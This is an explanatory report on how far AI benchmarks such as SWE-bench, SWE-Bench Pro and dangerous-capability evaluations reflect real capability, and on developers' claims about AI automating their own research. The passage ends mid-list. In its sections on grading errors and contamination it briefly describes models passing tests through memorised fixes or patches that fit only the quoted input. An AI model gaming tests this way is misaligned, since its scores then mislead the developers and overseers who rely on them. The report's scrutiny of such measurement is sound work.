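# Benchmarks as proxies for AI capability: what developers say about the limits of their own evaluations, and how to read a reported gain

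## What a benchmark score is meant to tell us

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they also use them to make decisions. OpenAI, for example, counts coding benchmarks among the evidence for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. A score is a proxy for something people care about but find harder to measure. For coding benchmarks, that is whether a model can do the work of a software engineer.

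Much of the doubt about benchmarks as proxies for capability comes from the people who build and report them. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two widely used coding benchmarks, first in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and then in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It had helped create one of them and had recommended the other only months before. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Raji and colleagues (2021), who define a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, "conceptualized as representing" some task or set of abilities. Anyone can inspect the dataset and the metric, but the claim that they represent that task or those abilities needs an argument.

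### The parts of a benchmark

Both benchmarks that OpenAI dropped descend from SWE-bench. It is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers store and jointly edit code. Users who find a fault in a project report it in a short post called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggests the contributor had written a test for the fix. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. After they also removed cases that would not install or run, 2,294 tasks were left.

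For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The test, which the model never sees, calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task.

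The grader is a program that restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch; the median task has 51 of them. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, reached 1.96%.

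The model also works through a harness, the software that writes the prompts, gives the model its tools and sets its limits. Jimenez and colleagues used a simple one, in which a keyword search picked files and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. Later harnesses let the model open files, run code and try again.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Many of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench turned out to be unfair. In one, the issue is a complaint that an option in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the fix also raises a deprecation warning in the exact words the maintainers later agreed on, in a discussion the model cannot see. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They graded each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue text was and, separately, on how likely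 the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI used the harshest of the three grades and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either question. These grades and other faults the reviewers noticed led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of the sample, and it drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

With the same harness, OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 16% on the full SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified tasks. Part of the difference could come from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had mostly removed impossible tasks.

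Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, working at the data company Scale AI, wanted tasks that were both harder and less likely to be in a model's training data. They dropped every fix of ten lines or fewer; in Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. The average Pro fix runs to 107 lines across four files. There are 1,865 tasks in three sets:

- a public set of 731, from 11 open-source projects
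- a held-out set of 858, from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one
- a commercial set of 276, from 18 private codebases that belong to start-ups.

The open-source projects all carry copyleft licences, which require people who build on the code to share the result on the same terms. The licences are meant to give AI companies legal reasons not to train on the code, which is a sensible guess about how companies behave. Human writers also rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on what the tests check, and named the functions the tests would call where necessary.

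### Four things that one number runs together

GPT-4o's score of 33.2% comes from running one version of the model once on 500 particular tasks, using an open-source harness called Agentless, but readers rarely interpret it so narrowly.

Readers may take a benchmark score as a measure of the model's performance, meaning the rate at which the same model in the same harness would solve tasks of this kind over many runs. One run gives an estimate of that rate, which luck and grading mistakes can both distort. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls testing that reports this sort of average *performance-oriented* and puts most current practice in that category.

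Capability is what a system can do when people make a reasonable effort to get its best work, which is known as elicitation. A benchmark score can fall far short of it. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-4's published scores ran from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a later one. The scores rose because people had learned to use GPT-4 better, not because it had become ten times more capable, and 28.3% was only the best result anyone had managed by then. For this reason, SWE-bench's maintainers keep a separate view for comparing models, alongside their main leaderboard for Verified, which ranks whole systems of model and harness together.

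A benchmark score is also meant to tell us whether a model is useful in real work, meaning whether a maintainer would accept its patch and whether it saves anyone time. Passing the tests does not show either. Jimenez and colleagues called test-based grading "insufficient" to guarantee reliable performance because they found that code from language models was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people.

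### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In a 1955 paper cited by Branford and Kraft, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a test needs construct validation whenever people read it as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. A ruler does not need it, but an intelligence test does, and so does SWE-bench when people read it as a measure of engineering ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If an intelligence benchmark has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. If construct validity is low, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

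*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) lays out the steps between an idea and a number as four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. For software engineering ability, the levels might look like this.

| Level | Meaning | Software engineering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Fixing faults, designing systems, finding out what a client needs, reviewing colleagues' code, keeping old software alive |
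| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that ties the term to things one can observe | The share of reported issues in established Python projects that a system can resolve from the issue and the code, without breaking anything |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces numbers | SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, its tests, the harness and the all-or-nothing rule |
| Measurement | The number | 1.96% for Claude 2 |

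The second row is a reconstruction, because Jimenez and colleagues go almost directly from describing their benchmark as a realistic software engineering setting to pull requests and tests. Wallach and colleagues think this jump from background concept to instrument is typical of machine learning. They argue that it creates a practical problem, because without a written definition, only people who can read the instrument can object to what it leaves out.

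*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the levels. In the scikit-learn task, the slippage is between definition and instrument, because a correct repair fails over the wording of a warning. Leaving out system design is slippage at a higher level, which improving the tests would not fix.

Making a benchmark's grading fairer can also narrow the ability it tests. Deng and colleagues added requirements and function names to SWE-Bench Pro to stop its tests from rejecting valid solutions. When they removed these and left only the problem statement, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to the tests rejecting valid solutions, which must explain some of it. But working out what a vague request requires is a large part of an engineer's job, and a model that is bad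 at it would also lose points here. The experiment cannot separate the two causes. Deng and colleagues say the standard version tests whether a model can carry out a change given "significant details", not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

Validity also depends on how a score is used. Wallach and colleagues point out that a measure can be valid enough in one context and fail in another. For example, a SWE-bench score might help someone choose a model to fix bugs in a Python library but be of little use for predicting how many engineers a bank will need in five years.

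### From a higher score to a more capable model

Benchmark reports usually present a score as a direct reading of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is an inference, and that the people who draw it rarely state their assumptions. Their starting point is the oldest model in educational testing, φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ the true one and ε random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with θ. Averaging right and wrong answers, as nearly every AI benchmark does, takes this model for granted. For people it is a fair approximation. With AI systems much of the error is systematic, so for a single test item *i* they write instead:

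φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the shift from the question's phrasing, r is the shift from settings such as the randomness in the model's word choice, and g is the shift from context such as the instructions that surround the task. The dots stand for any other influences. If one model scores higher than another, the gap includes the difference in θ and the differences in all the other terms.

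To get from "the score rose" to "the model is more capable", then, one needs four premises.

1. The grader marks right answers right and wrong answers wrong.
2. The two scores come from comparable conditions and differ by more than noise.
3. The model used the ability that the task's authors meant to test.
4. The tasks represent the work that people take the score to stand for.

The rest of the report tests these in turn. The first three are enough to conclude that "this model resolves more GitHub issues of this kind." Newspapers tend to report the broader claim that "this model is a better software engineer," which also requires the fourth.

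OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Grading errors do not necessarily invalidate a comparison between models. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a quarter of all correct answers, whichever model gives them. A model that really solves 60% of the tasks then scores 45%, and a successor that solves 80% scores 60%. The ranking is still correct, and the measured gain is 15 points instead of 20. The comparison becomes misleading when the errors favour one model over another.

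Scores also depend on test conditions. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 with its high reasoning setting scored 41.8% on those same public tasks in the main results, and 25.9% in runs with a cost limit of $2. The set of tasks can also vary under one name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. Scores are also noisy. A score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of tasks alone, so a lead of one point means very little.

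A model can answer a benchmark question correctly without having the ability the question is meant to test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Most people who can't name it will still pick Vientiane by elimination, and their answer will be marked the same as if they had known it. A coding model can get a correct mark in other ways, such as by having seen the fix during training.

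Batalis has an everyday example for the last premise too: most people know someone who passed the driving exam and drives badly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out two questions that measurement specialists would ask here. One is whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure (content validity), and the other is whether scores correlate with some outside sign of the ability, such as job performance (criterion validity). SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks are closer to paid work than its public ones, and GPT-5 solved only 15.7% of the commercial tasks. Deng and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of how hard company code is to navigate. That may be right, but models are also unlikely to have seen private code in training, and the scores alone do not show how much each factor matters.

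## What developers say about the limits of their own evaluations

Developers themselves have cast doubt on all four premises, mostly in launch posts and in system cards, the documents that companies publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. They describe five problems: tests that cover too little of the ability, graders that make mistakes, tasks that appeared in the model's training data, scores too high to separate the best systems, and results that change with the harness.

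### What the companies concede

In *When AI builds itself*, an article about AI systems that help develop other AI systems, Anthropic writes that public benchmarks "say a lot about the capabilities of these systems" but "can't reveal the impact AI systems are having on speeding up AI development itself". For example, a laboratory whose models write code much faster may still have to wait for computers to become available, or for someone to decide which experiment is worth running.

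Anthropic made a related point when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line tasks, against 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a higher-tier Anthropic model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, Anthropic explained that small score gaps between leading models no longer reliably match differences in real work, and that these two models are closer in use than their scores suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model at Fable 5.1's level "on most work". By the company's own account, then, a lead of more than ten points amounts to rough parity. Anthropic has some reason to play down a lead over its own higher-tier product, but the same caution should apply to Opus 5.5's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6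 Astra, which scored 57.9% on the test.

Safety tests have the same coverage problem. Anthropic's main alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends across about 2,000 simulated scenarios. The company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the testing "still has limits". Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports a broader admission that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release.

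OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that "automated scoring is tricky to get right". A good test has to accept every working solution, however it is written, and reject shortcuts that don't solve the problem. Loosening a test so that it accepts more working solutions can also let shortcuts through. Besides the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found serious faults in most of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined.

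In the same February post, OpenAI made the strongest statement by a developer on exposure in training, writing that improvements on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world ...". This goes a little further than the evidence. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall the wording or the fix for certain tasks, and that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it. These findings mean that exposure inflates the scores, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole of a rise.

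Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Anthropic later corrected this in a changelog entry, acknowledging that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set it had not trained on, which was possible only because the puzzles' owners had held that set back.

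CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings by rerunning its code on its data. Anthropic reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that, across the field, tests their builders expected to stay hard for years now saturate "in months". High scores on a saturated test still show that the systems have the skill it covers, but no longer show which system is better or whether next year's model improves on this year's.

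In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the guide suggests that the company thought the choice of harness could affect results. METR (2026) reported that its result still depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain behaviour by the model.

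A model's name can also cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's strongest, on all of its cybersecurity evaluations. But Help Net Security reports that in the service customers use, Anthropic passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The scores are therefore useful for judging what someone could do with Opus 5.5 if the safeguards failed, but a poor guide to the performance customers will get.

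### Isolated, gradable and affordable

Most of these problems arise because a benchmark task, unlike ordinary work, has to make sense on its own, be gradable by a person or program, and not cost too much to run.

Coding tasks are hard to isolate because they come from issues and pull requests that, OpenAI writes, were "originally created for human collaboration", often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. In one SymPy task from SWE-bench Verified, a contributor's pull request had repaired three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gave the model the report of only one fault but ran the tests for all three, so models often fixed the fault they had read about and failed the task. A human contributor would have seen the other two reports, or somebody would have mentioned them. Builders can write out every requirement in advance, as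 Scale AI did for SWE-Bench Pro, but then the model no longer has to find out what its client wants.

OpenAI notes that contributors write tests to check one particular change, not to accept any good solution. An automated test can confirm that a function returns the right value, but it is much worse at measuring readability and cannot measure whether the problem was worth a programmer's time. OpenAI's alternative is GDPval, in which experts from many occupations write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark each answer as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

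Cost limits how many tasks an evaluation can include and how long each can run. For its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One of them, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. As in AI research, competitors have to invent and test improvements, but the contest has a fixed goal, gives quick results and costs little.

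Builders can relax any one of these requirements if they accept a drawback elsewhere. Expert marking allows richer tasks but makes each result expensive to repeat. Records of real work inside a company need no artificial isolation, but outsiders cannot rerun the same work on another company's model.

### Proxies for dangerous abilities

Benchmarks matter most when companies use them to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both list capabilities that call for stronger safeguards if a model has them. Companies can rarely test these capabilities directly. Having a model make a new biological weapon would be too dangerous, and testing whether it could replace a company's research staff would require the staff to stop work for a while. Testers therefore use easier tasks that a dangerous model ought to be able to do.

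Such a task can rule out a danger but cannot show that one exists. Anthropic describes reproducing existing research, the skill that CORE-Bench tests, as "a prerequisite" for original research. A model that cannot rerun the code from someone else's paper is unlikely to produce a good paper of its own, but rerunning code is only one of many requirements.

Failing a test for dangerous capabilities can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass the test, and so would half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance falls to zero. If it passes, the chance rises only to 18%, because out of 100 such models, 10 would be dangerous and pass, and 45 would be harmless and pass. Once the test saturates and every harmless model passes, a pass leaves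 the chance at 10%.

A model's failure on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best work. If poor elicitation made a fifth of the dangerous models fail, a model that failed would still have a 4% chance of being dangerous, instead of none. METR faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked whether the model fitted the trend of earlier ones, extended the trend, and compared the predicted abilities with the dangers it had in mind. It also ran checks to make sure that it was not badly underestimating the model, many of which relied on specific assurances from OpenAI.

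Because passing an evaluation proves so little, companies often act on the possibility of danger. Anthropic writes that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its term for those concerning the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar precaution before Astra's release. On August 7, "preliminary evidence" of possibly critical cyber capabilities led the company to confine the model to more secure research environments. This disrupted work on Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, though researchers offset about 85% of the decline by using the capacity for other models.

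Anthropic pointed to particular failures to rule out the danger at its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. In its tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses we considered disqualifying" in that model. A specific weakness is better evidence than a low total score because experts can debate whether a weapon-maker needs the missing skill.

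### The threshold for automated AI research

AI research is harder to handle this way. The worry is that models could speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer keep up with the consequences. Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress.

Three system cards from 2026 show how the argument changes with the strength of the model. In June, Anthropic (2026) could clear Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, by comparing it with a stronger one. For Claude Opus 5 in July, and again for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had to add a judgement about its staff and its pace of work.

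| Model | AI research ability beside earlier models | Why Anthropic placed it below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation | The comparison itself |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Comparable to Mythos 5 | Not close to substituting for research staff; no dramatic acceleration due to AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 | Far from substituting for research staff; no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI on internal measures |

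Clearing a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one takes little effort, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over. A company can't use this method for its strongest model. A series of models that are each "comparable" to the last, or slightly better, could also cross a fixed threshold without any single step looking large.

In its finding on Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops AI. A doubling that lasted only a few weeks would not count, nor would one that came from new staff or more computing power. To separate AI's contribution from these other causes, the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which it cannot observe. "Do not show" is also weaker than "rule out", so how much reassurance the finding offers depends on whether the measures would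 detect such a doubling if one happened.

According to the card, external testing was consistent with this conclusion. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic did not pay METR, which drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. The evaluation is therefore a useful second opinion on the card's general conclusion, but it does not verify the twofold figure.

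### Surveys, records and judgment

When automated tests no longer separate models, companies turn to internal evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that the model raised their output about fourfold, according to a summary on the news site gentic.news. Measured in lines of code, the rise was eightfold. Another news digest, tokenfeed, reports that Anthropic considers lines of code an imperfect measure and believes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain and that the true number is somewhat below fourfold.

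Six months later, with stronger models in use, the same company could not find a sustained doubling in its pace of development. All of these figures can be honestly reported. Lines of code measure how much code people produce, and a survey measures what people believe about their own work, but neither measures how quickly a company produces better models. Someone with four times the output may spend part of it on work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anyone who estimates their own speed-up also has to guess how long the work would have taken without help.

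Anthropic also tests judgment on material from its own research sessions by comparing the next step a model proposes with the human's. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. On the hardest open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 points to 76% in May. Comparing next steps is closer to research than rerunning a published paper, but the result depends on who judges the steps, and other researchers cannot check the sessions.

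Another substitute is to pool many tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to an unofficial page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version, with data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the internal and public data overlap so little. Pooling can postpone saturation because new and harder tests can be added, but only Anthropic can use the scale it builds this way.

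Outsiders have complained about this shift towards private evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and describes the other evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but wrote that the company's process for such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on course to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Anthropic later placed Opus 5 below its research threshold. That may well be right, but readers have to take most of the published reasons on trust.

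### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, meant to make some of that private evidence public. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, and how independently. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

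Anthropic found from internal work records, including Slack messages, that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work it measured had reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution alone.

The word "leads" means less on this scale than it does in ordinary English. A person still writes the prompt and supervises, so someone other than Claude has usually decided that the task is worth doing. Raters also have to use judgment to separate AL3 from AL4, because they must distinguish "large portions" from "most" and close direction from supervision. Roughly two-thirds of the work is rated AL3, so a slightly more generous reading of the boundary could change the headline figure substantially.

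Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. People could not have read so many records, but this means Claude is rating Claude's contribution, and a model may share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates. If agents write a growing share of the records, the records may also change even where the work does not. Neither problem alone is likely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but both make the exact level doubtful. A comparison between the two months is reliable only if the same rater applied the same rules to both.

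The scale and the list of tasks behind such measurements are also new. Epoch AI has published a catalogue of over sixty tasks in AI research and development and scored each from 0 to 5 on how far current systems automate it. It calls the catalogue its "best first attempt" and asks readers to report tasks that it has missed or described wrongly. Any figure for the share of work that AI automates depends on such a list, because someone has to decide how to divide the work into tasks and how much each counts.

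Anthropic published the 26% figure on September 17 and wrote in a card five days later that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its researchers. Both can be true. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that this work now takes people no time, and that everything else takes as long as before. Development then takes 74% of the old time, so it goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For development to go twice as fast, the remaining work would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. That is possible, since Claude collaborates on most of it, so the index isn't enough to determine whether the card is right about the twofold threshold.

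### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition has no pass mark. It leaves open how often the system must succeed, and on which tasks, so the claim depends on the evidence that OpenAI published with it. Much of that evidence concerns activity:

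- By mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reads the 3.1 figure sensibly, as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents and not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing of use. OpenAI attaches its own warnings to the other figures. Its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, which by itself would allow more experiments, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics. It gives a reason, too: as agents take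 over the easy parts, the parts that resist automation take up more of researchers' time and hold everything else back.

OpenAI also measured whether agents succeed, which bears more directly on the claim. A model sorted researchers' requests by how long they would take a person and judged the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which includes human direction, but it suggests an intern who needs a good deal of supervision on jobs shorter than the few days the definition mentions.

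OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. Such tasks are more likely to be well defined, like repairing a script, than open-ended, like searching for a promising idea. This record of real work therefore favours gradable tasks, as benchmarks do. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the year, so part of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

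OpenAI's analysis of what agents do gives a better sense of the limits. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's catalogue, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

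These figures are not a basis for ranking the two companies. Anthropic reports the share of work that reaches a certain level of independence, while OpenAI reports that its agents have met a definition and supports this with data on use and success. The companies borrowed different things from Epoch AI, and neither has published a number that can be compared with the other's.

### What a caveat costs

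A sceptic can accept all these admissions and still give developers little credit for them. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. A company can put a record score in a chart, mention its limits further down, and get credit for both. The qualifications also tend not to reach the public. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the claim in its headline, where "drives" gives little hint of the supervising human in Anthropic's definition.

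OpenAI has done more than add caveats. It stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores, then retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Both decisions meant giving up numbers it could have kept advertising.

OpenAI gave up little by dropping Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the 80.9% belonged to a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The audit's main finding about grading, that tests rejected correct solutions, also suggested that models were better than their scores indicated. But OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models and published an example from GPT-5.2, which cast doubt on its own past scores.

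The retraction over Pro is harder to explain as self-interest. OpenAI had been reporting its own results on the benchmark and had urged other companies to do the same. Within months it had to admit that this advice was wrong, just after the best scores had risen by 57 points. With so many faulty tasks, there may not have been much left to gain above 80%, so OpenAI gave up little here too. But the retraction was public and specific, and anyone can check whether OpenAI goes back on it. The same is true of Anthropic's correction about ARC-AGI-1, in which the company disclosed something unflattering that readers could not have found out for themselves.

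The caveats on automated research have not yet met that standard. Anthropic admitted that its own models rated the work but did not adjust the 26% figure, and OpenAI's warnings about its metrics did not delay its announcement that it had reached the goal. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. If those evaluators rate a sample of the same work records, they could find out how far Claude's ratings can be trusted.

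## Grading errors and unequal test conditions

A grader can reject a correct answer (a false fail) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). A short formula gives the effect of both on a score:

S = C(1 − a) + (1 − C)b

Suppose a model truly solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 tasks, the model gets credit for 54 of its 60 correct answers and 8 of its 40 wrong ones, so it scores 62%. If the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers instead, the score rises to 70%, although the model is no better at the tasks.

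If a and b are the same for two models, these errors only narrow the gap between them. But a and b depend on the answers as well as the tests, so they can differ between two models under the same grader. Suppose one model, when stuck, writes a patch that handles only the exact input quoted in the issue, while another gives up. If the tests are weak, the first model will have a higher b. A model that tends to name its functions as the original programmer did will have a lower a than an equally good model that names them differently.

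A score alone does not show how often the grader was wrong. A model that solves 89% of the tasks would score about 62% if the grader rejected 30% of its correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which is the same score as a model that solves 62% and is graded without error. Somebody has to read the tasks, the tests and the answers to tell these cases apart.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

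In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the original fix that a good solution need not share. For example, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, filed an issue asking for its codebase diagrams to show the types that programmers had written into their code. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. The hidden tests import that function by name, so a patch that produces correct diagrams without it fails with an import error.

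Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, as in the SymPy task that checked for three fixes when the model had been told about only one bug. The remaining seven had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so they were more likely to have unfair tests. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, or about 16%. Brand and Denain (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. OpenAI's reviewers found faults at a higher rate in a larger group of tasks, so 16% is probably the better estimate.

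If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9%. This may partly explain why progress on the benchmark had slowed. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as an early sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

Both reviews concentrated on tasks that models had failed. This is a good way to find false fails, but false passes occur only among tasks that models pass, so neither review gives a useful estimate of b. However, b may not be small, since METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass the tests.

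### How a model can pass 80% of a test that is 30% broken

OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the tests and search the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

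OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the task description does not give, as in the pylint task.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the tests check and that a model could not reasonably infer.
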